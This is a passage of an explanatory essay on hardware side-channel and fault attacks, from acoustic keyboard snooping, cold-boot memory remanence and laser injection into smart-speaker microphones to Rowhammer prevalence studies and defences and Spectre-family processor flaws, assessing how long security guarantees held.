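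Kocher had described attacks that combine measurements in this way in 1998, but he then knew of no real system that was vulnerable to the combined attack and not to the ordinary one. By 2006, researchers had published practical combined attacks on masked smartcards. Masking still makes attacks harder, and manufacturers can strengthen it by splitting a secret into more pieces, but it has not made power analysis impossible.

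The most robust defence may be to accept the leak and design the system to tolerate it. A card can regularly replace its key with a new one derived from the old one, so that an attacker never collects enough measurements of the same key. It can also count how often it has used a key and stop at a limit. But this requires changing the whole system, including the terminals and servers that communicate with the card.

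### Keyboards and computer noise

The sound of typing can reveal which keys are pressed, although people who type a password generally assume that nobody can learn it without seeing the keys or getting into the computer. In *Keyboard Acoustic Emanations* (2004), Dmitri Asonov and Rakesh Agrawal of IBM used a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to recognise keys by their sound. It correctly identified 79 percent of 300 clicks among 30 keys on a PC keyboard, while random guessing would have been right about 3 percent of the time. In an easier test with two keys, recognition was just as good from 15 metres away as from close up, despite substantial background noise.

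To find the cause, the researchers swapped the K and L keys. The network then classified each key as the other, so the sound depended on a key's position and not on small differences between keys. Removing the neighbouring keys had no effect. The best remaining explanation was that the plate under the keys works like a drum, which sounds different depending on where it is hit.

The network did much worse on other keyboards of the same model. On one of them, its first choice was correct for only 28 percent of clicks, although its top four included the right key about half the time. Asonov and Agrawal concluded that this accuracy might not be enough to read ordinary text but would help considerably in guessing a password. The attacker also needed a recording of known text typed on the target keyboard, a requirement that Princeton CITP's *Acoustic Snooping on Typed Information* called unrealistic.

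That restriction lasted about a year. In *Keyboard Acoustic Emanations Revisited*, Zhuang, Zhou and Tygar (2005) recovered up to 96 percent of typed characters from a ten-minute recording without any known text, by using the regularities of English to work out which sound belonged to which key. An attacker could then use the method to guess 90 percent of random five-letter passwords in fewer than 20 attempts each.

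Leaks through sound were known before the 2004 keyboard paper. NSA's engineers had come across them by 1955. The survey *SoK* (2023) calls the 2004 paper a landmark but traces public research back to 1991, when Roland Briol showed that the noise of dot-matrix printers reveals the printed text. If the tally includes printers, the keyboard result is a variant, and a strict count of new classes would leave it out.

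Silent keyboards would prevent the attack. Asonov and Agrawal acknowledged that rubber keyboards and touchscreens cost more and were less comfortable to type on, and that a silent keyboard had contributed to the commercial failure of IBM's PCjr. Microphones have since become much more common near keyboards and keypads, and the revised survey, *SoK Acoustic Side Channels*, makes this point about smart speakers.

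Computers also make noise without moving parts. Components that regulate the processor's voltage vibrate as its power demand changes, sometimes producing a faint whine. In 2004 the cryptographer Adi Shamir and a colleague showed that different RSA keys produced different sounds, but they could not extract the keys. Extraction looked unlikely because an ordinary microphone registers at most about 20,000 vibrations a second, while a processor performs billions of steps in that time.

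About ten years later, researchers recovered complete 4,096-bit RSA keys from laptops within an hour, using either a mobile phone next to the computer or a more sensitive microphone 10 metres away. They made the software repeat the same key-dependent work thousands of times, which slowed the signal enough to hear. The developers released an update that randomised incoming messages, much like the blinding Kocher had proposed in 1996. The update stopped key extraction, but a listener could still tell one key from another.

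In this case, the software already included a protection against an earlier side channel. It performed the same multiplication whether a key bit was zero or one, and this strengthened the acoustic signal. The researchers also found that the ventilation panels of shielded enclosures block radio waves very well but let almost all the sound through.

### Memory that outlasts the power supply

Disk encryption protects the data on a stolen laptop if the thief cannot get the key. While the computer is running or suspended, the key is in its main memory, DRAM. *Lest We Remember* (Halderman, Schoen and colleagues, 2008) showed that DRAM keeps its contents for a while after losing power, and that they can be recovered without specialised equipment. Most security experts had assumed that the contents were lost almost immediately, or at least that recovering them required such equipment.

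A DRAM cell stores a bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the computer has to refresh each cell, usually every few thousandths of a second. The interval is set very conservatively because even rare errors would cause serious problems. It is the time for which a cell can be trusted to keep its contents, but people had taken it as a guide to how soon the contents would disappear.

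The researchers tested six computers made between 1999 and 2007. At normal temperatures, the memory took between about 2.5 and 35 seconds to fade completely. Chips cooled to about −50 °C typically lost less than 1 percent of their bits after ten minutes without power, and a chip in liquid nitrogen lost 0.17 percent in an hour.

Halderman and colleagues used the effect to defeat several popular disk encryption products, including Microsoft's BitLocker and Apple's FileVault. They could recover keys even after some data was lost, because encryption programs often save time by keeping values derived from the key in memory, and these serve as partial copies. With 10 percent of the bits gone, the researchers could reconstruct nearly any 128-bit key for AES, a standard cipher, within seconds.

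Chip specialists had known about the effect for 30 years. In a 1978 experiment, cooled DRAM kept its data for a week without a refresh. Anderson's 2001 textbook mentioned that memory could survive for several seconds at room temperature. Microsoft had also considered such attacks when it designed BitLocker. One of its employees acknowledged that the basic mode, which unlocks the disk without any user input, was vulnerable, but said the more advanced modes were not. Many people who relied on disk encryption had never heard of the problem.

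The defences were only partial, and Halderman and colleagues saw no simple fix. Some computers erase their memory when they start, but a thief can move the chips to another machine. Newer memory lost its data faster than older memory, which helps the defender, but manufacturers have a reason to make it hold data longer, because refreshing it less often saves power.

### Light that a microphone hears

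Smart speakers and phones often obey voice commands without checking who is speaking. Their owners depend on walls, locked doors and closed windows to keep strangers' voices from reaching the devices. In November 2019, Sugawara and colleagues reported that a laser could bypass these barriers, because the microphones in these devices respond to light as well as sound. If a beam's brightness rises and falls like a sound wave, the microphone produces the corresponding electrical signal.

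Researchers used a laser to control devices running Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri, Facebook's Portal and Google Assistant from up to 110 metres away, the longest distance they could use safely. The best earlier method for sending inaudible commands, which used ultrasound, reached less than eight metres. The laser also worked through closed windows and from another building. A beam no stronger than a laser pointer's was enough for many home devices, while phones and tablets needed about 12 times as much power. Depending on what the owner had connected, the researchers could open a garage door, unlock the front door or start a car.

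The attacker needs a clear line of sight to the microphone. According to Anderson's *Side Channels*, none of the side-channel attacks on phones and smart devices, including the laser attack, had yet become a major problem.

Physicists have known that light can produce sound since Alexander Graham Bell discovered the photoacoustic effect in 1880. Pulsing light heats a material in pulses, and the heating makes the material vibrate. Hackaday, a technology site, linked the result to this effect, but it was not clear that this was what happened in the microphones. Cyr, Sugawara and Fu wrote in *Why Lasers Inject Perceived Sound Into MEMS Microphones* (2021) that the original work had offered only passing conjectures about the cause. Many people assumed that the light was disturbing the microphone's electronics directly, as lasers do in fault attacks on chips.

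Both explanations were partly right. *How Lasers Exploit Photoacoustic and Photoelectric Phenomena to Inject Signals* (Cyr, Sumaria and colleagues, 2025) tested eight commercial microphones with light of different colours. It also used a vacuum chamber, because an effect that depends on heated air weakens when there is less air. In seven of the microphones, blue light worked mainly by heating and expanding the air. In six of them, infrared light's direct effect on the electronics was 2 to 100 times stronger than its heating effect.

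Of the six discoveries, this one would have been the hardest for designers to list as a threat. Each mechanism was in the scientific literature, but researchers took more than five years after the first demonstration to establish how much each contributed. Until then, a manufacturer could not easily tell whether fixing one would leave the device vulnerable through the other. Cyr and colleagues recommend parts that block light, better coatings over the electronics, and sensors that detect a laser. They suspect that ultrasonic and motion sensors may have similar weaknesses.

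### Signals across an air gap

Researchers have also demonstrated that software on an air-gapped computer can send data out by radio, sound, light or heat. Critics doubt that these covert channels are practical for most attackers, because the demonstrations assume that malicious code is already running on the isolated machine and that a receiver is nearby. The first assumption is easier to meet if the air gap is there to contain the software on the machine.

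### From one demonstration to a general risk

None of the six discoveries depended on physics new to science. In each case, some group of specialists already knew about the effect.

| Discovery | Who knew about the effect | Years before the discovery | Main reason for the surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Programmers, designers of high-security systems | No clear date | People expected the leak to be too small |
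| Faults | Satellite and mainframe engineers | No clear date | People missed its relevance |
| Power | Smartcard manufacturers | 9 to 18 | People expected the leak to be too small |
| Keyboard sounds | Researchers who studied printers | 13 | People missed its relevance |
| Memory | Chip physicists | 30 | Most missed its relevance, but Microsoft knew |
| Laser light | Physicists | 139 | People missed its relevance |

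The classification is a matter of judgement, and the longest gap exaggerates the delay because smart speakers did not exist in 1880. Still, the pattern is fairly consistent. A review that included specialists from neighbouring fields might have caught several of these problems earlier, whereas closer study of the cryptography alone would not have.

A successful experiment proves that a guarantee can fail, but most of these experiments were too small to show how common the weakness was. Halderman and colleagues tested six computers, and Asonov and Agrawal tested a handful of keyboards and keypads. Even the power analysis figure of almost 50 products includes only successful attacks, and the 1999 paper doesn't include the number of products that resisted, if any.

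First demonstrations are an even weaker guide to how hard an attack will be later. Within a year, attackers no longer needed a training recording, and in about ten years computer noise went from a curiosity to a way of stealing keys. Sugawara and colleagues stopped at 110 metres because their corridor was that long, not because they had reached a physical limit. Attacks can also get harder, as they did when manufacturers masked their smartcards or when denser memory lost its data faster. A buyer who judges a threat by the limitations in the original paper is likely to underestimate it, unless somebody has since developed a defence.

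Laboratory results are the weakest evidence of actual use. The banking industry delayed its smartcards because researchers had shown that the cards were vulnerable, not because of a wave of thefts. *Side Channels* concludes that people have consistently underestimated some side channels while spending unreasonable sums on protection against others. They could not have distinguished the two groups using demonstrations alone.

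## Measurements across many memory chips: Rowhammer

Researchers demonstrated most of the effects described so far on a handful of devices. Rowhammer, in which heavy use of one part of a computer's memory changes the data stored beside it, has been tested much more widely. Since 2014, researchers have looked for it in hundreds of memory modules (the small circuit boards that carry memory chips) and in more than 800 computers in ordinary use. The share found vulnerable varies between studies from 11 to 100 percent, mostly because the studies used very different methods.

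### How one row of memory disturbs another

Each cell of DRAM, a computer's main memory, has a capacitor that stores a bit as charge and a transistor that acts as a switch. The cells form a grid, and all the cells in a row share a wire, the wordline, that operates their switches. To read anything in a row, the computer opens the row by raising the voltage on its wordline, and every cell in the row releases its charge into a set of amplifiers. This destroys the stored data, so the amplifiers immediately write it back. The computer then lowers the voltage and can open another row.

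Each time the voltage rises and falls, some cells in neighbouring rows lose a little extra charge. One opening does no harm, but if a program opens the same row often enough before the neighbours' next refresh, a neighbouring cell can lose so much charge that its bit flips. The refresh then writes the wrong value back to the cell.

DDR3, the usual type of memory in the early 2010s, refreshes every cell at least once every 64 milliseconds. Opening and closing a row takes about 50 nanoseconds, so a row can open about 1.3 million times between refreshes. *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) reports errors after as few as 139,000 openings.

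They could only suggest physical causes, such as electrical coupling between neighbouring wires. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) gives a fuller explanation. Tiny defects near the active wordline trap electrons while its voltage is high and release them when it drops. Some of these electrons drift into a neighbouring cell, which turns a one into a zero. In cells on the other side of the wordline, its electric field pulls electrons out and not all of them return, which turns a zero into a one. Earlier models predicted errors in only one direction in a standard test, but real chips show both. Engineers therefore spent 12 years designing defences mainly from measurements, without a complete theory.

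Manufacturers had been shrinking cells for decades to fit more memory on each chip. A smaller cell holds less charge, so a smaller loss can cause an error. It also sits closer to its neighbours, and small variations in manufacturing make more cells unusually sensitive. *From Fleet to Lab* (Taneja and Qureshi, 2026) puts the number of times a row must be opened to cause an error at about 140,000 in 2014 and 4,800 in 2020, though the two figures come from different kinds of test. The decline seems to have levelled off since then. Recent measurements of DDR5, the current generation, lie between 5,000 and 12,000.

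### The guarantee that failed

Operating systems give each program its own part of memory and rely on the hardware to keep the program from changing anything else. Kim and colleagues express this as two rules: reading must not change any data, and writing must change only the address the program writes to. Rowhammer violates both rules. Their test program only read from memory, yet it flipped between about 16,000 and 23,000 bits on each of three computers with different Intel processors, and 59 on one with an AMD processor.

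The program used no privileged instructions, although the researchers ran it in a memory-testing environment instead of a normal operating system. They predicted that an attacker could use the effect to take control of a computer, but did not try to do so. Mutlu, one of the 2014 researchers, writes in *Retrospective* (2023) that Google's Project Zero published the first such attack in 2015.

It seems more reasonable to count Rowhammer as a new class of attack. Designers had regarded disturbance between memory cells as a reliability problem, and Rowhammer let ordinary software cause the faults without anyone touching the machine. Under a strict count, it would be a variant of fault injection, which was already a known class.

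The time to break is also open to interpretation. Memory isolation is decades old, but the oldest module in which Kim and colleagues found errors dated from mid-2010. On that basis, vulnerable chips had been on sale for about four years when the paper appeared. The guarantee probably held against this effect until manufacturers changed their production process.

### What manufacturers knew before 2014

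Since the Intel 1103, the first commercial DRAM chip, manufacturers had known that memory cells can disturb each other. They isolated the cells better and tested finished chips for errors. One standard test, called "hammer", wrote to each cell a thousand times and checked the cells nearby. It looked for the right kind of error but was more than a hundred times too short, because even the most sensitive module in the 2014 study needed 139,000 openings.

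Screening for leaky cells would not have helped much either. Kim and colleagues identified about a million cells in each of three modules that lost their charge unusually fast. Rowhammer corrupted only 700, 220 and 19 of these cells, respectively. Finding every vulnerable cell in a module could take several days of continuous testing, which is hard to justify for a cheap, mass-produced part.

At least one company, Intel, understood the specific problem by 2012, when it filed several patent applications on "row hammer" that proposed defences such as counting how often each row opens. The first application became public in January 2014, while Kim and colleagues' paper was under review. Mutlu confirms that people in the industry knew of the problem, but says nobody had comprehensively measured it or demonstrated it in detail on real systems. The problem was therefore known privately at least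 two years before it was known publicly, a far shorter gap than the 42 years for stray radio signals.

### The prevalence studies

Kim and colleagues caused errors in 110 of 129 DDR3 modules. The rate was similar for all three manufacturers, at 37 of 43 modules, 45 of 54 and 28 of 32. Age made a much bigger difference, as every module from 2012 and 2013 had errors and none from before mid-2010 did.

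*FLIPPYRAM*, by Heckel, Fiedler and colleagues, summarises four later studies. Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien tested laptops in 2015. Pietro Frigo and colleagues (2020) and Patrick Jattke and colleagues (2021) tested DDR4, which succeeded DDR3 and had a built-in defence. Wei He and colleagues (2023) studied 33 modules to find what makes errors more likely.

Heckel and colleagues presented a much larger study in February 2026. They prepared about 3,000 USB drives with software that tests a computer automatically, and handed them out at conferences and universities. Participants could also download the software. Between December 2024 and June 2025, they uploaded 1,006 sets of results from 822 computers, some of which they tested more than once.

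| Study | Method | Tested | With errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, 2014 | Laboratory equipment controlled DDR3 modules directly | 129 modules | 110 | 85% |
| Seaborn and Dullien, 2015 | Software ran on complete laptops | 29 laptops | 15 | 52% |
| Frigo and colleagues, 2020 | Software used a new method against DDR4's defence | 42 modules | 13 | 31% |
| Jattke and colleagues, 2021 | Software searched automatically for ways past DDR4's defence | 40 modules | 40 | 100% |
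| He and colleagues, 2023 | Researchers varied the factors that contribute to errors | 33 modules | 6 | 18% |
| Heckel and colleagues, 2026 | Automatic software ran on participants' computers | 1,006 datasets | 126 | 12.5% |
| Heckel and colleagues, 2026 | Same study, with each computer counted once | 822 systems | 93 | 11.3% |

### Why the figures range from 11 to 100 percent

The studies differ too much to show a trend, even though the table might seem to show memory becoming safer after 2014, apart from one odd result in 2021.

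Most of the modules Kim and colleagues tested were recent, and the recent ones were the most vulnerable, while Heckel and colleagues' participants had hardware of all ages, from DDR2 to DDR5. These participants were mostly security researchers, students and other enthusiasts, and nobody knows how many people ran the test without sharing their results. In that study, 27 percent of the datasets from DDR3 computers showed errors, compared with 9 percent for DDR4.

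Testing memory in a laboratory also raises the figures. The equipment used in 2014 operated the memory directly and could open rows at nearly the maximum speed. Software on an ordinary computer has to work through the processor, which limits how fast it can open rows. Seaborn and Dullien's test may also have missed some vulnerable laptops, because it assumed a memory arrangement that some of them may not have had.

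The biggest problem in the 2026 study was that the tools often failed. Most of them must first work out how the computer distributes data across its memory chips, which manufacturers do not document. This step succeeded in only 453 of the 1,006 datasets. Heckel and colleagues divide the 126 datasets that showed errors by these 453 and report a rate of 27.8 percent. However, two of their seven tools don't need the information, and the study's breakdown by processor implies that 29 of the 126 came from computers on which the step had failed. Excluding those leaves 97 of 453, or about 21 percent.

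The tools also worked much better on Intel processors, where 15.8 percent of datasets showed errors, than on AMD processors, where 1.3 percent did. Researchers had developed most of the tools on Intel machines. Longer tests found errors more often, in 4.7 percent of three-hour tests, 10.6 percent of eight-hour tests and 30.7 percent of 60-hour tests. The 60-hour figure may partly reflect the type of computer, because the study's researchers ran those tests in their own university's computer rooms.

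The two DDR4 studies from 2020 and 2021 show that a better tool can find many more vulnerable modules. The share of modules found vulnerable rose from 31 to 100 percent in under two years. The researchers tested different sets of modules, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

None of the 83 datasets from DDR5 computers showed errors. If the tools worked properly on DDR5, this would be fairly strong evidence of safety. If the true rate of datasets with errors were *r*, the chance of 83 clean results would be (1 − *r*) to the power 83, which is below 5 percent when *r* exceeds about 3.5 percent. But Heckel and colleagues think they probably undercounted vulnerable DDR5 systems, because ZenHammer, the only tool that had caused errors in DDR5 at the time, appeared too late for them to add it to their software.

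They were proved right in September 2025, when researchers at ETH Zurich and Google announced Phoenix, an attack that caused errors in all 15 DDR5 modules they tested. All 15 came from SK Hynix, so the result is weak evidence about other manufacturers' modules. Still, the earlier rate of zero in 83 was mainly due to inadequate tools.

### What large samples add

Unlike the early researchers on power analysis, Kim and colleagues tested a large sample and also recorded the devices that resisted. The 19 unaffected modules were among their most informative results. Most were old, and the errors began at about the time each manufacturer introduced a new version of its chips, which suggested a cause in the manufacturing process. The results also meant that owners of older computers had less to worry about.

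Large samples can also reveal differences that need explaining. In the 2026 study, 2.4 percent of Micron's modules were vulnerable, compared with 28.6 percent of SK Hynix's and 31.7 percent of Samsung's. Earlier studies had not found such a gap. Micron's defence may be better, or researchers may have unintentionally built their tools to defeat the other two companies' defences.

Repeated measurements show how far to trust a single test. In *DiscoRD*, Olgun, Bostancı and colleagues (2026) tested almost 318,000 rows of memory on 212 DDR4 chips, measuring a thousand times for each row how many openings it takes to cause an error. Manufacturers don't disclose this threshold, so anyone who designs a defence has to measure it, but it changes unpredictably. The lowest value on a chip shifted by at least 21 percent over time, and a row that was the most sensitive in one measurement could rank 213th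 in another.

A defence that relies on one measurement can therefore fail even if the measurement was accurate. Olgun and colleagues estimated that for the worst module, such a defence combined with simple error correction would let through an uncorrectable error about once every 14,200 hours (1.6 years). Regularly checking the memory and adding protection for rows that had already failed would extend this to about 2,100 years. A handful of demonstrations would not have provided enough data to calculate these figures.

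Population studies measure how many machines existing tools can affect, which is usually a minimum for the number that are vulnerable. They don't measure how many machines have been attacked.

### A sequence of defences

Engineers have responded to Rowhammer with a series of defences, each with its own guarantee. The dates below are approximate for defences that spread gradually.

| Defence | Introduced | First public failure | Interval |
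|---|---|---|---|
| Faster refresh | 2014–2015 | 2014 | None |
| Error correction in servers | Before 2014 | 2019 | 5 years after Rowhammer became public |
| Targeted refresh in DDR4 | About 2014 | 2018 or 2020 | 4 to 6 years |
| DDR5 protections | About 2021 | 2024 | About 3 years |
| Per-row counting | 2024, in the DDR5 standard | None known | Over 2 years so far |
| Error correction on NVIDIA graphics cards | Recommended July 2025 | August 2026 | 13 months |
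| Microsoft's Sigries | By 2026 | 2026, by calculation only | Too recent to say |

Nobody could redesign the chips already in people's computers, so almost all system vendors made the chips refresh more often. Kim and colleagues had already measured the limits of this approach. They grouped their modules by type and age, and in 36 of the 40 groups that contained vulnerable modules, at least one module would still have failed at twice the normal refresh rate. The worst module needed a rate nearly eight times higher than normal, and at that rate refreshing would take up 11 to 35 percent of the memory's time.

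Servers often already had error correction, which stores extra bits so that the computer can correct one wrong bit in a group of 64 and detect two. Three wrong bits can pass unnoticed. In one of the most vulnerable modules of 2014, about 9.7 million groups had one wrong bit, 181,856 had two, 2,248 had three and 18 had four. Error correction would have repaired most of this damage, but an attacker needs only a few uncorrected errors. Heckel and colleagues credit Lucian Cojocar and colleagues with showing in 2019 that error correction was ineffective against Rowhammer.

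DDR4 chips introduced targeted refresh, which tries to detect rows that open unusually often and refreshes their neighbours. Manufacturers claimed that these chips were free of Rowhammer but kept the details secret. Frigo and colleagues, whose team included Mutlu, disproved the claim in 2020. Heckel and colleagues also list a 2018 paper among those that got past the defence, so the first failure may have come two years earlier. According to a review of 48 hardware defences (titled *SoK*, like the acoustic survey), manufacturers left out so much circuitry to cut costs that the chips remained vulnerable to more sophisticated attacks.

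Kim and colleagues had suggested a cheaper method that doesn't track anything. Whenever a row closes, the computer refreshes one of its two neighbours with a small probability *p*. The chance that a particular neighbour gets no refresh during *N* openings is

(1 − *p*/2)^*N*

With *p* at 0.001 and *N* at 100,000, the chance that the defence fails in one refresh period, a fraction of a second, is about 2 in 10²². Over a year of continuous attack, it is about one in ten trillion. But the result depends heavily on *N*, the number of openings that causes an error. If *N* falls to 50,000, the risk over a year rises to 0.7 percent. At 5,000, the defence would fail in about 8 percent of refresh periods. Engineers can compensate by raising *p*, but the extra refreshes slow the memory down. Because shrinking cells have lowered *N*, even a sound defence now slows memory more than it used to.

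DDR5 gave chips more time for protective refreshes when a program opens rows frequently. Jattke and colleagues still caused errors in one DDR5 module with ZenHammer in 2024, and Phoenix extended the result to 15 modules a year later.

The DDR5 standard has since added per-row counting, which counts exactly how often each row opens. Kim and colleagues had dismissed a counter for every row as too expensive in 2014. Taneja and Qureshi put its slowdown at about 8.4 percent even when nobody is attacking. They describe it as a principled solution, in contrast to targeted refresh, and report no break of it. However, two years without a reported break is weak evidence that it is secure, because that period is counted from the publication of the standard and does not show how many people have tested finished products.

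### Graphics memory

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first Rowhammer errors in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), an NVIDIA A6000 workstation card. The errors occurred despite the card's built-in targeted refresh. One user of a shared card could use them to tamper with another's data, and the researchers reduced the accuracy of a neural network this way.

In July 2025 NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error correction, noting that the researchers had found it effective. It was effective against the attack at that time, which produced about 16 errors per gigabyte, so two errors were unlikely to fall in the same group of bits. A later attack, GDDRHammer, produced 758 per gigabyte.

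GPUThor, from the same University of Toronto group as GPUHammer, reached between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips on four NVIDIA workstation cards with error correction off, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026). At that rate, errors did coincide. With error correction on, a day of testing one part of an A6000's memory produced 11 errors that the card could detect but not correct. Each stopped every program on the card until someone reset it. Another error went undetected and corrupted data.

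The researchers also gained full control of the host computer, reusing code from the earlier GPUBreach attack. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that they did this on all four cards, while The Hacker News mentions only the A6000.

They published their paper on 25 August 2026, 13 months after NVIDIA's advice, but they had told the company on 29 April and kept the work confidential until August (CyberInsider, 2026). The guarantee had therefore lasted less than ten months. Coordinated disclosure gives vendors time to respond, but it also makes guarantees appear to last slightly longer than they did when the time to break is measured to the publication date.

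NVIDIA based its advice on a test against the only GPU attack known at the time. The error correction was no worse a year later; it had looked sufficient because the first attack was weak.

### An industrial defence under review

Microsoft recently deployed its own defence, Sigries, in the Azure Cobalt 200, a processor for its data centres. Sigries normally tracks the busiest rows with a small set of counters. If there are too many to track, it switches to random refreshes like those Kim and colleagues proposed. Ordinary programs rarely trigger the switch, so they run at full speed. The switch could leave a brief gap in protection, which Microsoft's engineers limited to an hour a year for each section of memory.

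Taneja and Qureshi calculated that an attacker could nevertheless cause a failure in about one second on average. Random refreshing alone would last 13 years on the same processor. Each of Sigries's two methods is secure if a row starts out undisturbed, but a row can already have accumulated some disturbance under one method when the other takes over. The limit of an hour a year also applies separately to each of the thousands of sections in the processor's memory, so it is less strict than it sounds.

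Taneja and Qureshi calculated this failure, and nobody has demonstrated it on a Cobalt 200. Microsoft has not published all of Sigries's settings, so they had to infer the rest. They were also proposing a rival design. But their conclusion doesn't seem to depend on the exact settings. If the defence stayed in its random mode ten times longer than they assumed, the average time to failure would rise only to about ten seconds.

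According to Taneja and Qureshi, Sigries is also the first commercially used defence that its designers have described in detail in a research paper. That openness probably helps explain why outsiders found a problem so soon, whereas DDR4's manufacturers kept their method secret and nobody disproved their claim for years. A defence can therefore be broken quickly because it was examined more closely, as well as because its design was weaker.

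Better defences will take a long time to reach every machine. Large cloud companies have started to reuse memory from retired servers. Taneja and Qureshi consider today's DDR5 modules insecure against Rowhammer and expect that the modules may stay in use for more than a decade.

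## Audits of processor designs: Spectre and its successors

Rowhammer affects only some memory modules, so researchers have to test many of them to learn how common it is. Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that became public in January 2018, exploit the design of the processor. They let a program obtain data that belongs to someone else even when every part works as its engineers intended. Processors of the same design generally share the flaw, so researchers can cover much of the industry by running the same tests on one or two dozen designs.

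### Working ahead on a guess

Imagine an archive that keeps its books in the basement. A visitor asks the clerk to open a confidential personnel file, read the last digit of a salary and fetch the encyclopaedia volume with that number. While a colleague checks whether the visitor may see the file, the clerk goes ahead to save time, reads a 7 and brings up volume 7. The colleague then refuses permission, so the clerk hands over nothing and keeps volume 7 behind the desk. The visitor next asks for volumes 0 to 9 in turn, which anyone may borrow. Volume 7 arrives in seconds instead of minutes, so the visitor learns that the salary ends in 7.

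Processors often can't tell which instructions come next until data arrives, so they predict the likely path and execute it in the meantime. This is called speculative execution, and it saves time when the prediction is right. When the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces of the work remain, as Gordon explains in *New type of attack can slip past the defenses* (2026).

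Many of these traces are in the caches, which hold recently used data. A processor can read its nearest cache in about a nanosecond, while main memory can take about a hundred times longer. Discarding a wrong guess does not remove the data it brought into the cache, so an attacker's program can time its own reads to work out what the discarded instructions fetched. According to *Memory Under Siege* (Hassan, Roy and Rahaeimehr, 2025), the largest cache usually serves several processor cores at once. In a cloud data centre, those cores may be running programs for different customers.

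Meltdown closely resembles the archive story. The attacker's program requests forbidden data, and the processor briefly works with it before the permission check takes effect. In Spectre, the attacker manipulates the processor's predictions so that another program, which has permission, briefly handles its own secrets in a way it never would in a normal run.

### Whether the effect is physical

These attacks count as physical breaks in a broad sense, because the time a computation takes is a physical trace of it. The case for leaving them out of a strict count is fairly strong, though. Engineers built caches to deliver data sooner, and nothing unexpected happens in the silicon.

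One way to distinguish a design flaw from a physical effect is to ask whether it would appear in a simulation of the chip's logic that ignores the electronics. Spectre would, but Rowhammer would not, because it depends on charge escaping from physical memory cells. In *Phantom Trails*, De Faveri Tron, Isemann and colleagues look for leaks like Spectre in chip designs before they are manufactured.

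The later failures of Spectre defences also look more like engineering errors than surprises from physics. *SpecIBT* (2026) attributes many of them to implementation mistakes, poor trade-offs between security and speed, unclear attacker models and overly optimistic assumptions. This family therefore belongs in an estimate of how often hardware isolation fails for any reason, but not in an estimate of how often designers are surprised by physics. In the broader estimate, there is a reason to treat Spectre as a new class, since designers evidently had not considered that discarded work could leak anything, although it could also be classed as a variant of the timing attacks of 1996.

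### Twenty-two years, then several discoveries at once

Intel's Pentium Pro, released in 1995, was among the first mass-market processors to use speculative execution. Almost every Intel processor released over the next 22 years was potentially vulnerable to Meltdown.

Researchers had published warnings before Spectre was disclosed. In 1996 Kocher named caches as a likely source of leaks. Ten years later, Zhenghong Wang and Ruby Lee of Princeton described a covert channel that relied on speculation. In July 2017 the security researcher Anders Fogh reported that he had tried to use speculation to read protected memory. He recovered no data, but he saw signs that the processor kept working after a forbidden request.

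Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero reported Spectre to Intel, AMD and Arm, and later found Meltdown as well. Paul Kocher discovered Spectre independently. Teams at Graz University of Technology and the German company Cyberus Technology also discovered Meltdown before it was public. The chip companies had planned to announce the flaws on 9 January 2018, but moved the date to 3 January after journalists noticed unusual changes to Linux, the open-source operating system.

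Meltdown went undiscovered for about 22 years, and then two more discoveries followed the first within roughly six months. At a steady rate of one discovery every 22 years, the chance of another in the next six months would be about 2 percent, and the chance of two would be about 1 in 4,000. So either people were searching much harder or the flaw had become much easier to find.

Both probably happened. Hassan and colleagues' table of attacks includes several precise methods for timing shared caches, published in 2014 and 2015, which gave researchers the tools they needed. The teams were also reading the same papers, so their discoveries were less independent than the calculation requires. The 22 years are weak evidence of how hard the flaw was to find, because for most of that time hardly anyone was looking for it with suitable tools. The repeated discoveries also make it more plausible that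 somebody found Meltdown earlier and kept quiet, although they are no evidence that anyone did.

### Automated searches

*TREVEX* (2026) reports that researchers have found most of the later attacks by hand, and it presents a tool for finding them automatically. The tool runs on finished processors and does not need the manufacturer's plans. It looks for data that leaks between programs during speculation.

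Its developers tested 20 microarchitectures (internal designs that families of chips share) from Intel, AMD and the Chinese company Zhaoxin. The tool reliably found known flaws on affected machines and exposed gaps in the vendors' documentation. It also found a new flaw in AMD processors, Floating Point Divider State Sampling (FP-DSS), which leaks data through the unit that divides numbers with fractional parts. An ordinary program, or even a malicious website, could use this flaw to obtain data from the operating system.

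AMD judges the practical risk to be limited because the leak exposes only certain data and because operating systems rarely do this kind of arithmetic. In April 2026, it rated the flaw 2.0 on a ten-point scale and described a setting that operating systems can use to block the leak. The affected processors belong to the Zen and Zen+ generations, the first of which appeared in 2017, so the leak went unreported for about nine years.

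In 2023, *Speculation at Fault* described a tool that tests real processors against an exact specification of what they may reveal and treats any other leak as a violation. One of the leaks it found came from integer division. FP-DSS appears to be the floating-point counterpart of that leak. If so, researchers took about three years to find it despite having a strong hint about where to look.

Automated searches for processor flaws are often too narrow. Chen, Cui and Zhang (2024), in *BETA*, criticize earlier tools for often focusing on particular attacks or wasting effort on uninformative tests. De Faveri Tron and colleagues warn that tools built around templates of known flaws may find only similar ones. Their own tool uses no templates. On BOOM, an open-source processor design, it found every known Spectre and Meltdown variant within 24 hours, plus a new variant.

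Audits of newer manufacturers' chips show that a flaw already known in one part of the industry can reappear in another. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that researchers from CISPA, a German security research centre, and KU Leuven examined commercial chips based on RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. They found that the SiFive P550 and T-Head's Xuantie C910 and C920 were vulnerable to all four major Spectre variants. On the C910, they read the operating system's memory at 338 bytes per second. Spectre had been public for eight years, but the defences developed for Intel and Arm processors do not carry over directly to RISC-V.

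### Guarantees that fell in 2025 and 2026

After 2018, Intel's main protection against Spectre's second variant was a feature called eIBRS. It labels each prediction with the privilege level of the program that produced it, so that an ordinary program cannot influence predictions in the operating system. All major operating systems relied on it.

*Branch Privilege Injection* (Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi, 2025) showed that the labels can be wrong. The processor updates its predictions with a slight delay. If it switches to the operating system in the meantime, it can give an ordinary program's prediction the operating system's label. The same kind of delay defeated Intel's prediction barrier, a command meant to erase old predictions when the processor switches between programs. The attack worked on six generations of Intel processors and leaked up to 5.6 kibibytes per second.

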